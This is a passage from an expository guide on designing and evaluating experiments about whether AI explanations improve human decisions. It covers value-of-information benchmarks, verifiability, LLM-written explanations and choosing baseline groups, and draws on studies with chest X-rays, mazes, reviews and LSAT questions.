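*R*₀ = max over *a* of E[*u*(*a*, *s*)].

The rational benchmark is the average score of an ideal reasoner who sees the features *x* of each case, knows exactly how likely each state is given those features, and picks the best action each time:

*R*(X) = E over *x* of { max over *a* of E[*u*(*a*, *s*) | *x*] }.

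Suppose, for example, that 40 percent of patients have films that indicate an 80 percent chance of disease, and the rest have films that indicate a 15 percent chance. Overall, 41 percent of patients have the disease. Ordering a biopsy for everyone scores 0.41 on average and ordering none scores 0.5, so the baseline is 0.5. The ideal reasoner orders a biopsy only for the first group and scores 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.62. Reading the films therefore raises the ideal reasoner's average score by 0.12 per patient.

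Guo, Ustun and Hullman get about the same value, roughly 0.12 or a quarter of the baseline, from hospital records of chest X-rays, with heart trouble as the disease and blood tests to establish who had it. They call this difference the theoretic value of explanation. It is the first of three quantities:

| Value | Formula | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic: the most that good use of the case information could add | *R*(X) − *R*₀ | Cases with known answers |
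| Human-complementary: the part that people's decisions do not yet capture | *R*(X) − *R*(H) | The same, plus people's decisions without the explanation |
| Behavioural: what the explanation actually changed | *B*(with) − *B*(without) | An experiment with and without the explanation |

*R*(H) is the score of an ideal reasoner who sees only the person's decisions. It gives people credit for information they have but use badly. A physician who orders biopsies for exactly the wrong patients would score terribly, but an ideal reasoner could reverse each decision and be right every time. *B* is the participants' actual average score.

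The researchers consider it an advantage that the theoretic value does not depend on the explanation. If the value is small, no explanation can help much on that task, and a different task is a better use of participants. The value does depend heavily on the utility function. In the invented example, suppose missing the disease becomes more serious, so that skipping a biopsy scores 0.2 instead of 0.5. The best blanket policy is now a biopsy for everyone, which scores 0.41. The ideal reasoner scores 0.44, so the value of reading the films falls from 0.12 to 0.03, although the films have not changed. Where the right utility function is unclear, the researchers suggest calculating the value for many utility functions and reporting the lowest.

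In the biopsy example the human-complementary value was also about 0.12, so the decisions captured almost none of the useful information in the films. However, the researchers generated those decisions by applying a fixed rule to radiologists' reports. No physician made them, so the figure illustrates the method but is weak evidence about real physicians.

They also calculated how well an ideal reasoner would do with the explanation alone, without the film. Similar cases helped more than feature highlights from LIME and SHAP, but every type of explanation fell well short of the full value. In this task, an explanation could help physicians mainly by improving how they read the film.

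### Two earlier experiments, reanalysed

Guo, Ustun and Hullman applied their measures to the hotel reviews and to two tasks from Bansal and colleagues' experiments, in which people judged whether book and beer reviews were positive.

On the hotel reviews, people's decisions without explanations captured only about a fifth of the available value, leaving plenty of room for improvement. Compared with seeing the AI's answer alone, heat maps had a behavioural value of 0.10 (95 percent interval 0.07 to 0.13) and similar reviews had a value of 0.08. On the book and beer reviews, most explanations contained almost no information beyond what people's decisions already reflected, and the behavioural values ranged from −0.02 to 0.01. The researchers argue, plausibly, that their framework would have predicted this failure, but they made the calculation after the results were known.

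Random heat maps also raised workers' scores on the hotel reviews, which complicates the success of the real ones. The random maps had a behavioural value of 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10), most of what the real ones achieved, although randomly chosen words give no information about whether a review is genuine. The AI was right far more often than the workers, so anything that made the workers agree with it more would have raised their scores. A large theoretic value shows that better decisions are possible, but the design needs further comparisons to show whether a gain in the experiment came from better use of the information.

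The benchmark is hard to estimate for images and text. Almost every X-ray is unique, so a naive calculation would let the ideal reasoner memorise the answer to each one and score perfectly. Guo, Ustun and Hullman therefore group similar cases into clusters, estimate the chance of disease in each cluster from half of the data, and accept a clustering only if it performs almost as well on the other half. But the ideal reasoner then sees only which cluster an X-ray belongs to, while a physician sees the X-ray itself, so the physician could score above the benchmark. The researchers address this by giving participants the cluster information too, though it is hard to imagine doing that with X-rays. In practice, a benchmark for images is better treated as an estimate of the room for improvement than as a hard limit.

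A physician who sees the patient in person may also know things that the dataset lacks. To check for this, researchers can add people's decisions to the features and see whether the ideal reasoner's score improves. If it does, people have private information, and the higher score is the right benchmark.

### Why explanations can help people but not an ideal reasoner

The framework leads to a surprising result. If an explanation is calculated from the features of the case and the AI's prediction, it adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who has both:

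*R*(features, prediction, explanation) = *R*(features, prediction).

The proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. If one signal can be produced by processing another, without further access to the truth, then the processed signal cannot lead to a better score than the original on any decision problem. An ideal reasoner can calculate the explanation from the film and the prediction, so being given it as well cannot raise the reasoner's score. The explanation cannot lower the score either, because the reasoner can ignore it. For the same reason, even the prediction does not help an ideal reasoner who has everything that went into it.

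The result depends on the person seeing all of the AI's inputs. If the AI has read blood tests that the physician has not, an explanation that mentions a raised value gives the physician new information. Researchers should record what the person and the AI can each see. Otherwise, they may attribute a gain to the form of an explanation when it came from the extra facts in it.

It also limits Chen and Talwalkar's machine-learning screening test. A perfect learner that already had the inputs would never improve by also receiving the explanation. The test can detect a benefit only because the model learns imperfectly, and the model's weaknesses may differ from people's.

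An explanation shown alongside its inputs can help only because people are not ideal reasoners. In an appendix, Guo, Ustun and Hullman describe how it could help. A physician may take in only roughly what an X-ray shows, and a box around the upper lobe may make the relevant evidence easier to find. Another physician may judge the chances correctly but choose carelessly under time pressure. An explanation can help that physician see whether the AI's suggestion fits what they already know, and adopt it when it does.

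Both routes require some prior knowledge. Someone who knows nothing about X-rays or about the AI has no basis for judging the suggestion or the box. Only an explanation that directly gives the probability that the AI is right could help such a person. A task can therefore have a large theoretic value and still be a poor choice for the participants available. The hotel review task is close to being such a case, since the workers could barely do better than chance on their own.

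Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) tested in *COMPLLLM* whether information that is redundant for an ideal reasoner can help real people. They trained a language model to compare a text with someone else's recommendation and point out evidence that the recommendation does not reflect. For X-rays, the model picks out findings in the radiologist's report, such as fluid around the lungs, that an image-based AI had not taken into account. This is a broader notion of explanation than usual, because the evidence may count against the advice.

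In one experiment, 232 people judged whether a chatbot's last reply in a conversation was toxic. They always saw the conversation and the verdict of one group of annotators. They were right 49.8 percent of the time with no further help, 48.2 percent when they also saw a stronger model's bare prediction, and 60.9 percent when they saw the missed evidence. All of that evidence was already in the conversation, so the improvement came from making it easier to find or use.

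The same experiment illustrates a weak starting point. Across all the test conversations, the annotators' verdict was right 84.7 percent of the time, and an ideal reasoner with the added evidence would have been right 87.8 percent of the time. If the conversations in the experiment were typical, participants could have gained far more by copying the verdict they were shown than they gained from the evidence. Guo, Ustun and Hullman warn that when people start below the baseline like this, the behavioural value can exceed the theoretic value. They take this as a sign of poor task design, because telling participants how common each answer is could improve their scores.

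### What the AI's advice adds to what the person knows

The AI's accuracy alone says little about how useful its advice is to a particular person. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, measure what the advice adds. Let *v*(H) be the value of the person's own information when used perfectly, and *v*(A, H) the value of that information together with the AI's. The marginal value of the AI is the difference, *v*(A | H) = *v*(A, H) − *v*(H), and

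gain from the advice = *v*(A | H) − penalty for using it badly.

If the penalty is larger than the marginal value, people decide worse with the AI than without it.

Advice with little value on its own can have a high marginal value. In one of their examples, a disease affects 1 patient in 1,000. A physician and an AI each detect 70 percent of cases and each raise a false alarm for 1 percent of healthy patients. If one raises an alarm and the other has not yet been consulted, the chance of disease is 6.5 percent, which may be too low to justify treatment. If both raise an alarm and their errors are independent, the chance is 83.1 percent. By contrast, an AI that reads the same X-ray as an expert and picks up the same signs may be very accurate and still add almost nothing to what the expert already knows.

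Much of the penalty can come from counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a physician sees a shadow on an X-ray, and the AI suggests pneumonia because of the same shadow. The physician will be too confident if they treat the suggestion as an independent opinion. Amin and colleagues analyse this mistake in a model where the person and the AI each estimate a quantity from a pool of clues. The overlap *λ* is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The advice always helps if *λ* is below one half, but a weak AI makes the person's estimates worse if *λ* is above one half.

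The range of AI precision in which the person and the AI do better together than either does alone can be narrow. When prior knowledge is as precise as the person's own information and the overlap is 0.67, the model's formulas give a range from about 0.7 to 1.1 times the person's precision. Below that range the person does better alone, and above it the AI does. The range disappears when the overlap is 0.75 or more. The model is stylised and assumes that people always ignore the overlap completely, so researchers cannot use these figures to choose an AI for a study. The figures do suggest looking for tasks where the AI draws on evidence that people lack or tend to overlook.

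Blackwell's theorem implies that if people have all of the AI's inputs, an explanation cannot raise the marginal value in the formula for the gain. It can only reduce or increase the penalty. It could reduce the penalty, for example, by showing that the AI's suggestion rests on the shadow the physician has already seen. An explanation can therefore help little on a task where people already combine the advice with their own knowledge almost perfectly, even if the advice itself is very valuable.

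Amin's model assumes that people know how accurate the AI is. Often they do not, especially when a model is new or someone uses it for an unfamiliar task. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when a person can be sure of benefiting anyway. In their model, someone who knows exactly how the AI's predictions relate to the truth can benefit from any new information in them. Someone who knows only that the predictions are at least somewhat informative has a guarantee if the AI's errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with their own, so that the AI tends to err low where they err high. With positively correlated errors, a guarantee exists only if

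*γ* < *δ* × (share of the variation in the person's judgements that is noise).

Here *γ* is the largest covariance that the person considers possible between the two sets of errors, and *δ* is the smallest covariance between the AI's predictions and the truth. If a quarter of the variation in an expert's judgements is noise and *δ* is 0.4, *γ* has to stay below 0.1, and the limit is lower for a better expert.

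Byun and Wilder then compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5. Human and GPT-5 errors had a correlation of 0.963 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, and 0.216 on predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments. They tried to lower the correlation with different prompts, for example by telling the model to argue against the obvious answer. Only one of twelve combinations of prompt and task made the correlation negative.

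The first correlation probably overstates how much people and the model share blind spots, because two forecasters who both put an event at 50 percent miss by the same amount whatever happens, even if they know entirely different things. Still, the results are a reason not to assume independent errors when planning a study. The 96 percent ceiling for two judges who are each right 80 percent of the time depends on that assumption, and even a correlation of 0.216 would lower it to about 92.5 percent.

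### Checking a task with a pilot study

Cases with known answers are enough for a first check of whether an explanation could improve accuracy on a task. If 95 percent of the chest X-rays in a dataset are normal, someone who calls every X-ray normal is already 95 percent accurate, and an explanation could add at most five percentage points. In that case, researchers could choose a more balanced set of X-rays, or score a missed pneumonia more heavily than a false alarm if it does more harm.

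For the next check, a few people from the intended group judge the cases without the AI. Comparing their answers with the AI's, case by case, gives the share on which both are wrong. This share cannot be calculated from average accuracies alone. Small pilots estimate it only roughly. If a pilot finds four shared errors in 100 independent judgements, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 10 percent, which puts the ceiling between about 90 and 99 percent.

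A second small group should see the AI's advice without an explanation, since an explanation has to improve on this group's performance. If the ceiling is 96 percent and the group already scores 94, an explanation that helps people choose between their own answer and the AI's can add at most two points. Guo, Ustun and Hullman recommend piloting without explanations for another reason. Once researchers know what information people's decisions fail to reflect, they can select explanations that supply it. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) tests whether human and AI decisions each contain information that the other does not use.

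Keeping only the cases on which people and the AI make different errors leaves more room for an explanation to help and makes a small study more sensitive, but it also makes the explanation look more useful than it would be in ordinary practice. Researchers who select cases this way should also estimate the effect for the usual mix, weighting each type of case by how often it occurs. If the AI is so accurate that the usual mix contains hardly any useful disagreements, average accuracy is probably the wrong outcome to study, and the experiment should measure whether people catch the AI's rare failures.

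## Choosing an explanation that lets people check the answer

Once a task leaves room for better decisions, researchers need an explanation that could produce them. Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an explanation helps to the extent that it lets a person check whether the AI's answer is correct. Checking has to take less effort than solving the problem from scratch, since otherwise the person could just as well ignore the AI.

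### Checking instead of solving

The main example is a maze. The AI says whether any path leads from the entrance to the exit. A person who sees only the answer has to trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws its path, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Computer scientists know many problems of this kind, for which finding a solution probably takes exponential time but checking one is quick. The drawn path saves people a slow search, even though it adds no information that the maze lacks.

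Even an AI that is usually wrong can be useful if people can easily check its answers. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that picks the right label for an image, out of 1,000 possible labels, only 10 percent of the time. A person working alone is right 80 percent of the time. If the AI's explanations always let this person tell whether its answer is right, they can accept the correct answers and label the other images themselves, which raises their accuracy to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82 percent.

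The drawn path lets people verify a "yes" but not a "no". If the line reaches the exit without crossing a wall, a path exists. If it crosses a wall, the AI's reason is wrong, but another path may still exist. When the AI answers "no", it has no line to draw. A box on a chest X-ray has a similar limit. It can help a physician quickly confirm a shadow in the upper lobe, but it cannot show that the rest of the film is clear.

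A small change in the question can remove the benefit. Suppose the maze has three exits and the person has to say which is nearest. A path to the recommended exit does not show that the other two are farther away. Fok and Weld predict that showing only this path would not lead to complementary performance, but that showing the shortest paths to all three exits would. Even then, people could only check that the three paths are valid and compare their lengths. They would have to trust that the AI had not missed a shorter one.

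The same type of explanation can let people check an answer on one task but not on another. When a person asks where Albert Einstein was born, an AI answers "Ulm" and highlights the sentence in a trusted reference work that gives his birthplace. The person can check the answer by reading that sentence. When a person asks whether a film review is positive, an AI answers "yes" and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. But the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible, and the person has to read the whole review to find this out, as they would have done without the AI.

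The film review is an example of a plausible reason for a wrong answer. Fok and Weld also describe the opposite failure, a bad reason for a right answer. An AI might correctly diagnose lung cancer from a scan but highlight an artefact outside the lung. A physician who rejects the diagnosis because of the highlight makes a mistake, and one who disregards the highlight still has to read the scan from scratch, so the explanation saves no time. Bad reasons can still help people spot wrong answers if the AI is wrong more often when its reasons are bad, and Fok and Weld acknowledge that glaring errors in explanations have helped people in some studies.

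### The evidence in Fok and Weld's table

Fok and Weld compare their theory with 29 results from earlier studies. For each, they record whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer and whether people and the AI achieved complementary performance.

| Does the explanation enable verification? | Number of results | Complementary performance |
|---|---|---|
| No | 21 | No |
| No | 3 | Yes, but people also achieved it with only the AI's answer and confidence |
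| Yes | 5 | Yes |

The classification fits the results perfectly, but Fok and Weld made it themselves after the results were known. Some of their decisions could have gone the other way. They put the plates-of-food experiment under "no", although a participant who noticed that the AI had mistaken churros for sweet potato fries had good evidence against its answer. They also count written rationales as letting people verify answers to quiz questions but not to logic questions. And they describe verifiability as a spectrum, while the table has only "yes" and "no". The pattern would be more convincing if independent raters had classified the explanations without knowing the results.

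Fok and Weld prefer complementary performance to "appropriate reliance", which can mean either reliance that turned out well or reliance that was sensible given what the person could expect. But several of the failures in the outcome column, including those on hotel reviews and plates of food, are weak evidence about verification because the AI far outperformed people on those tasks.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure verifiability instead of classifying explanations by eye. Raters judge whether an AI's answer is correct, both from the answer alone and with the AI's justification. The researchers sort the cases into four groups by whether the answer was right and whether the judgement from the answer alone was right. The score is the raters' accuracy with the justification, averaged over the four groups with equal weight. A rater who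 accepts every answer scores 0.5, even if the AI is right 90 percent of the time.

In a small test of the method, 19 undergraduates judged answers to competition-level mathematics problems. They were right 83.6 percent of the time without justifications and 80.9 percent with them, so the justifications did not help people who could already check the answers well. For the rest of their work, Zhu and colleagues used language models as raters, which agreed only moderately with the students. On this measure, more accurate AI models tended to give less verifiable justifications, mainly because raters missed more of those models' wrong answers, perhaps partly because strong models fail mostly on hard questions. Rewriting the justifications in a clearer style gave mixed results, while marking factual claims that had failed an outside check raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09. Language models don't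 tire of reading, so they are poor stand-ins for people for measuring how much effort a layout saves.

### The maze experiments

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) directly varied how much effort it took to check an AI's answer. In five experiments with 731 online participants, people had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was normally right 80 percent of the time, close to the 83.5 percent that people managed alone in pilot studies. Some participants also saw the AI's path, which went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. The mazes were easy (10 × 10 squares), medium (25 × 25) or hard (50 × 50).

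| What the researchers compared | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A path drawn on the maze, or the AI's answer alone | 340 | Less overreliance with the path on hard mazes, no clear difference on easy or medium ones |
| The same path drawn, or written out as "left, up, right" and so on | 340, half of them from the first experiment | More overreliance with the written path on medium and hard mazes |
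| Paths that make the AI's error more or less obvious | 286, of whom 31 were new | No overreliance among the 15 people whose path turned blue after crossing a wall |
| A bonus of 50 cents or 1 cent per correct maze | 114 | Less overreliance with the larger bonus |
| How much pay people would give up, out of 100 credits, to have the explanation | 76 | About 17 credits more on medium than on easy mazes, and 19 more for drawn than for written paths |

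The second experiment keeps the information in an explanation the same but changes how much work it takes to use. The written directions give the same route as the drawn line, but the reader has to match each word to a step in the maze. In an exploratory analysis, people with written directions overrelied on the AI about as much as people with no explanation.

The results for easier mazes are inconclusive. On the statistical model's scale, the 95 percent interval for the reduction in overreliance was 0.9 to 2.8 for hard mazes, −0.3 to 2.1 for medium mazes and −1.7 to 2.2 for easy ones. The interval for easy mazes is consistent with no difference, which Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted and count as confirmed, but it is also consistent with a sizeable effect in either direction.

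They explain overreliance by proposing that people engage with a task when the benefit seems worth the effort. People can solve the maze or check the path, or they can accept the AI's answer with no effort and put up with some errors. Suppose the AI is wrong on one maze in five, and checking lets the person correct every error. Checking is then worth 10 cents per maze with the 50-cent bonus, but only a fifth of a cent with the 1-cent bonus. A drawn path makes engaging more worthwhile by reducing the effort, especially on mazes that are hard to solve unaided.

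The mazes were a favourable setting for this idea because every wrong path had a visible flaw, which real explanations of wrong answers often lack. The blue line is even less realistic, because a program that could detect the illegal step could reject the AI's answer itself.

Vasconcelos and colleagues had first tried the idea in two studies using questions about Wikipedia text, with the AI's answer highlighted in a passage of one or five paragraphs. This is close to the Einstein example, so Fok and Weld's theory would predict a benefit. The effects did not appear to be large, and the researchers stopped both studies early without reporting figures. They suspect that even five paragraphs were easy to skim. Many participants did describe skimming or searching, which fits this explanation, but the researchers arrived at it after the fact. The maze evidence, though strong, therefore does not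 establish that highlighted sources reduce overreliance in ordinary reading tasks.

### Explanations written by language models

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a success on a task that Fok and Weld's table lists under "no". Eighty science and engineering students, 20 per group, answered ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The researchers chose six questions that ChatGPT-5 got right and four that it got wrong.

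| What students saw | Accuracy | Followed the AI when it was right | Gave the correct answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| The answer and a probability for each choice | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| The answer and an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| The answer and the AI's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Students who saw the AI's explanations outperformed the AI alone, which was right 60 percent of the time. They followed more of its correct answers and recovered from more of its errors. This may be because the researchers asked the model for a sentence or two about every answer choice, which let students compare the arguments for each. If the expert explanations covered only the recommended answer, the AI's explanations may have helped more because they covered every choice, not because an AI wrote them. *Evaluating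 the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* tests a related format that argues both for and against the AI's answer.

The result needs repeating with more than 20 people per group. The study had no group without AI, so it is unclear whether students did better with the AI than they would have done alone. Even with the best explanations, students left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected. Cohen and colleagues report identical test statistics for accuracy and for recovery from errors, so one is probably an error in the paper.

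Written explanations were less successful on visual puzzles, in which people choose the missing panel of a pattern from eight options. Among 100 students in five groups, accuracy was 24.6 percent without AI and between 53.5 and 60.5 percent with it. No form of support was significantly better than the AI's answer alone. Students with written explanations followed 84.2 percent of the AI's correct answers but recovered from only 16.2 percent of its errors. Students with probabilities followed 75.8 percent of its correct answers and recovered from 37.5 percent of its errors, although the differences in recovery between groups were not quite statistically significant (p = .055).

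Cohen and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to translate words into shapes, which would be the same problem as with the written maze paths. Their experiment can't confirm this, because the groups also differed in the puzzles they saw and the AI model that gave the advice. In a smaller experiment, 27 students saw the AI's answer first and its explanation afterwards. The answer raised their accuracy from 37.0 to 49.8 percent. After they saw the explanation, their accuracy was 48.8 percent, but they were more confident.

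*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of explanations with those of links to sources. Its 308 participants each answered eight difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. The AI answered half of the questions incorrectly.

| What people saw with the AI's answer | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
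|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| An explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations alone made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. Sources alone improved accuracy in both cases. Adding an explanation to the sources raised accuracy by 6.5 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when the AI was wrong. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate AI, adding an explanation would raise average accuracy once the AI was right more than about 57 percent of the time, but people would still miss more of its errors than with sources alone.

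Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link to a source. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link were right 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent for people who had links but did not open any. Part of that gap may exist because people who choose to open links differ from those who don't. People who opened links also spent about twice as long on a question. The sources in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, so worse ones would presumably help less.

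Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers accidentally contradicted the answer. For the question about Brazil, the AI wrongly answered "yes", then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People were right 30.3 percent of the time when they saw a contradiction, compared with 16.7 percent when the explanation was consistent. About 70 percent still accepted the wrong answer despite the contradiction. Kim and colleagues did not vary the contradictions deliberately, so differences between the questions could explain some of the gap.

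When the evidence appears next to the answer, people don't have to click to find it. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), participants checked details that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30 percent of the details were wrong. One group had the full article, another had three passages that a search algorithm had picked from it, and a third had a language model's explanation of the answer. People with the passages were about as accurate as people with the full article, and faster. People with explanations were also fast but caught fewer errors. The full article may still be safer for complicated answers, because three passages can leave out something important.

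Evidence can also protect people from misleading explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking study in which participants had easy access to the evidence documents. Explanations did not increase overreliance, and participants often used the documents to spot explanations that were persuasive but misleading.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players in tournaments with 16 AI agents. In one part of the game, a team gave its own answer, saw the answers and explanations of two AI agents, and then gave a final answer. Accuracy rose from 42.8 percent for the teams' first answers to 81.7 percent for their final ones. When explanations cited specific clues from the question, teams abandoned wrong answers 12 percent more often. Players can easily check a cited clue because they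 have just heard the question.

However, players also favoured explanations that contained quotations or resembled the question's wording, and neither feature was among the best predictors of a correct answer. Only grounding in evidence was among both the six best predictors of correctness and the six best predictors of the players' choices. The study was observational, so agents that cited clues may simply have been better in other ways. Explanations also seem to have played a small part in the improvement. Judging by the teams' discussions, 4.4 percent of decisions were based on explanations and 54.8 percent on agreement with an AI.

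### Questions to ask before testing an explanation

Designers can weed out many weak explanations by trying them on a handful of cases, including some of the AI's real errors.

1. *What would the person check?* It should be possible to write down the steps, such as reading a quoted sentence and comparing it with the answer. If all the person can do is judge whether the reason sounds sensible, the explanation is likely to persuade people of wrong answers too.
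2. *How much effort does checking take compared with doing the task alone?* A few people can try both while someone times them. The time should include opening links and matching words to a picture.
3. *What does the explanation look like when the AI is wrong?* Invented errors are often easier to spot than real ones, as with a path that goes through a wall.
4. *Which answers can it confirm or rule out?* A box may support "pneumonia" but can't support "normal". If there are several possible answers, the person may need evidence about each of them.
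5. *Do the intended users know enough to check?* A box around a shadow is little use to someone who can't tell pneumonia from other causes of a shadow.
6. *How good is the evidence itself?* A link may be dead, a source may not support the claim, and a set of passages may omit the one that matters.
7. *What happens after someone finds an error?* They still have to solve the problem. If they can't, they need a way to pass the case to someone who can.

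## Choosing the comparison groups and running the experiment

An experiment on AI explanations has to compare people who see them with a baseline, and the choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. In the beer-review task that Bansal and colleagues ran, people who saw the AI's advice with an explanation judged 88 percent of the reviews correctly. That was six points better than people working alone and four points better than the AI alone, but one point worse than people who saw the same advice with the AI's confidence and no explanation. Only the last comparison measures the effect of the explanation.

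### What each comparison isolates

The effect of an explanation, which Guo, Ustun and Hullman call its behavioural value, is how much higher people score on average with the advice and explanation than with the same advice alone. "The same advice" means the same answers to the same cases, with the same confidence figure if there is one. If anything else differs, its effect may be mistaken for the explanation's. In the X-ray experiment by Prinster and colleagues, for instance, the boxes were tighter when the AI was more confident, so part of any benefit could have come from that hint about its confidence.

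| Group | What participants see | What researchers learn by comparing it with advice plus explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | The case | How much the advice and the explanation help together |
| AI alone | No participants needed | Whether the person adds accuracy to the AI |
| Advice only | The case and the AI's answer | What the explanation adds to the bare answer |
| Advice with confidence | The same, plus how sure the AI is | Whether the explanation adds anything to a single number |
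| Advice with an uninformative explanation | Something that looks like an explanation but contains no reasons | Whether the content matters, or only the presence of an explanation |

People working alone are a poor baseline for testing an explanation because the AI's advice usually helps even without one. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) had 50 people per group predict either a person's income category or whether a defendant would reoffend. The explanations were rules, sets of facts about the person that were enough to determine the AI's prediction. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled this experiment with others and is the source of the accuracies below.

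| Task | Person alone | Advice only | Advice with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 64.0% | 70.0% | 73.0% |
| Reoffending | 63.7% | 63.9% | 60.0% |

On the income task, people scored six points higher with the bare advice and another three with the rules, but those three could be due to chance. Without the middle column, the rules would seem to have added all nine points. On the reoffending task, the advice made almost no difference and people with the rules did worse.

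A group that works without the AI is still worth including. It shows whether the AI's advice makes people perform worse, and researchers need its answers to see how much people's errors overlap with the AI's. Scoring the AI alone requires no participants, but researchers should do it on the cases used in the experiment, because a published accuracy figure may come from an easier or harder set.

Showing people the AI's confidence score is a demanding baseline. Bansal and colleagues chose it because most models can produce such a score and because it tends to be lower when the model is wrong. On their beer reviews, the AI made one error in the 25 reviews it was most confident about and seven in the other 25, so people who see the score already know a good deal about when to be careful. The raw scores were badly calibrated, which would have made the baseline easier to beat, so the researchers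 first corrected them using separate data.

However, their experiment had no advice-only group, so it cannot show how much the confidence scores contributed. Confidence scores do not always help. In a dog-breed recognition experiment that Schemmer and colleagues include in their analysis, people were right 79.9 percent of the time when they saw the AI's answer and 80.1 percent when they also saw how certain it was. Researchers who want to measure the effects of both confidence scores and explanations can use four groups: advice only, advice with confidence, advice with an explanation, and advice with both.

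The uninformative explanation is the rarest of these controls. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) notes that very few studies use one, and describes an experiment in which such explanations made people agree with an AI much more often than no explanation did. There are several ways to build one:

- A sentence can restate the advice. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, taught chess tactics with a program that recommended moves. Some players read "This move is the most advantageous", and others read "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Players found the two kinds about equally satisfying, but those who got real reasons did better on later puzzles. The experiment tested what players had learned, since the later puzzles came without advice.
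- Highlights can fall on random words, as in Lai and Tan's experiment on hotel reviews. They look like the real ones, though a careful reader may notice that they make no sense.
- Participants can see a real explanation that belongs to another case. This matches the length and style best, but it may contradict the case on the screen and make people suspicious of good advice.

If people do equally well with the real explanation and the uninformative one, the content probably did not help them. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) found something similar for confidence in *Quality Without Usefulness*. Language models acting as judges grew more confident when they received an explanatory text, and the presence of text accounted for this better than its content. Because the judges were language models, the result is not evidence about people.

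Every extra group takes participants away from the main comparison. With 300 people whose scores have a standard deviation of 5.5 points, two groups of 150 estimate the effect of an explanation to within about 1.2 points. With six groups of 50, the margin is about 2.2 points. A team with few participants should therefore fill the groups with and without the explanation first, and add a group that sees the uninformative version if it wants to claim that the explanation's content matters.

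### The experiment on reviews and law-school questions

Bansal and colleagues gave explanations a fair chance to help by choosing test items on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that copying the AI would not produce the best score. Their 1,626 online workers judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered reasoning questions from the LSAT. In pilot studies, people working alone had been right on 87 percent of the beer reviews, 85 percent of the book reviews and 67 percent of the LSAT questions. The researchers then chose 50 reviews of each kind on which the AI was right 84 percent of the time, and 20 LSAT questions on which it was right 65 percent of the time.

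Each participant did one task in one group. One group had no help, and another saw the AI's answer with its confidence. The rest saw the answer, the confidence and an explanation in one of three designs. The *one-sided* design highlighted the words that counted most towards the AI's answer. The *two-sided* design also highlighted, in another colour, the words that favoured the opposite answer. The *adaptive* design was one-sided when the AI was confident and two-sided when it was not. The highlights came from LIME, except in one further group for each kind of review, where a researcher chose them by hand to test whether better highlights would help. For the LSAT questions, the explanations were short arguments that a researcher wrote or adapted from a preparation book. There were 17 groups of roughly 100 people in all.

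| | Beer reviews | Book reviews | LSAT questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 82% | 87.5% | 58% |
| AI alone | 84% | 84% | 65% |
| Advice with confidence | 89% | 90.5% | 69.5% |
| One-sided explanation added | 88% | 92% | 68.5% |
| Two-sided explanation added | 87.5% | 91% | 68% |
| Adaptive explanation added | 88% | 92% | 70% |
| Adaptive, with highlights chosen by hand | 89.5% | 91% | – |

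Many of these figures come from Schemmer and colleagues' dataset and are approximate. For example, they imply that advice with confidence improved accuracy on book reviews by 3.4 percent in relative terms, while the original paper gives 2.2 percent.

People who saw the AI's advice and confidence did better than people alone and better than the AI alone on every task, so complementary performance was possible. No explanation significantly improved on that result, but participants liked some of the explanations. On the beer reviews, 70 percent of those with the hand-picked adaptive highlights said that the AI had helped them, compared with 57 percent of those who saw only its confidence.

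The averages hide two opposite effects. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, one-sided explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews, so a one-point gain in accuracy on those reviews cancels a loss of just over five points on the other eight. An experiment with very few AI errors could not measure both effects.

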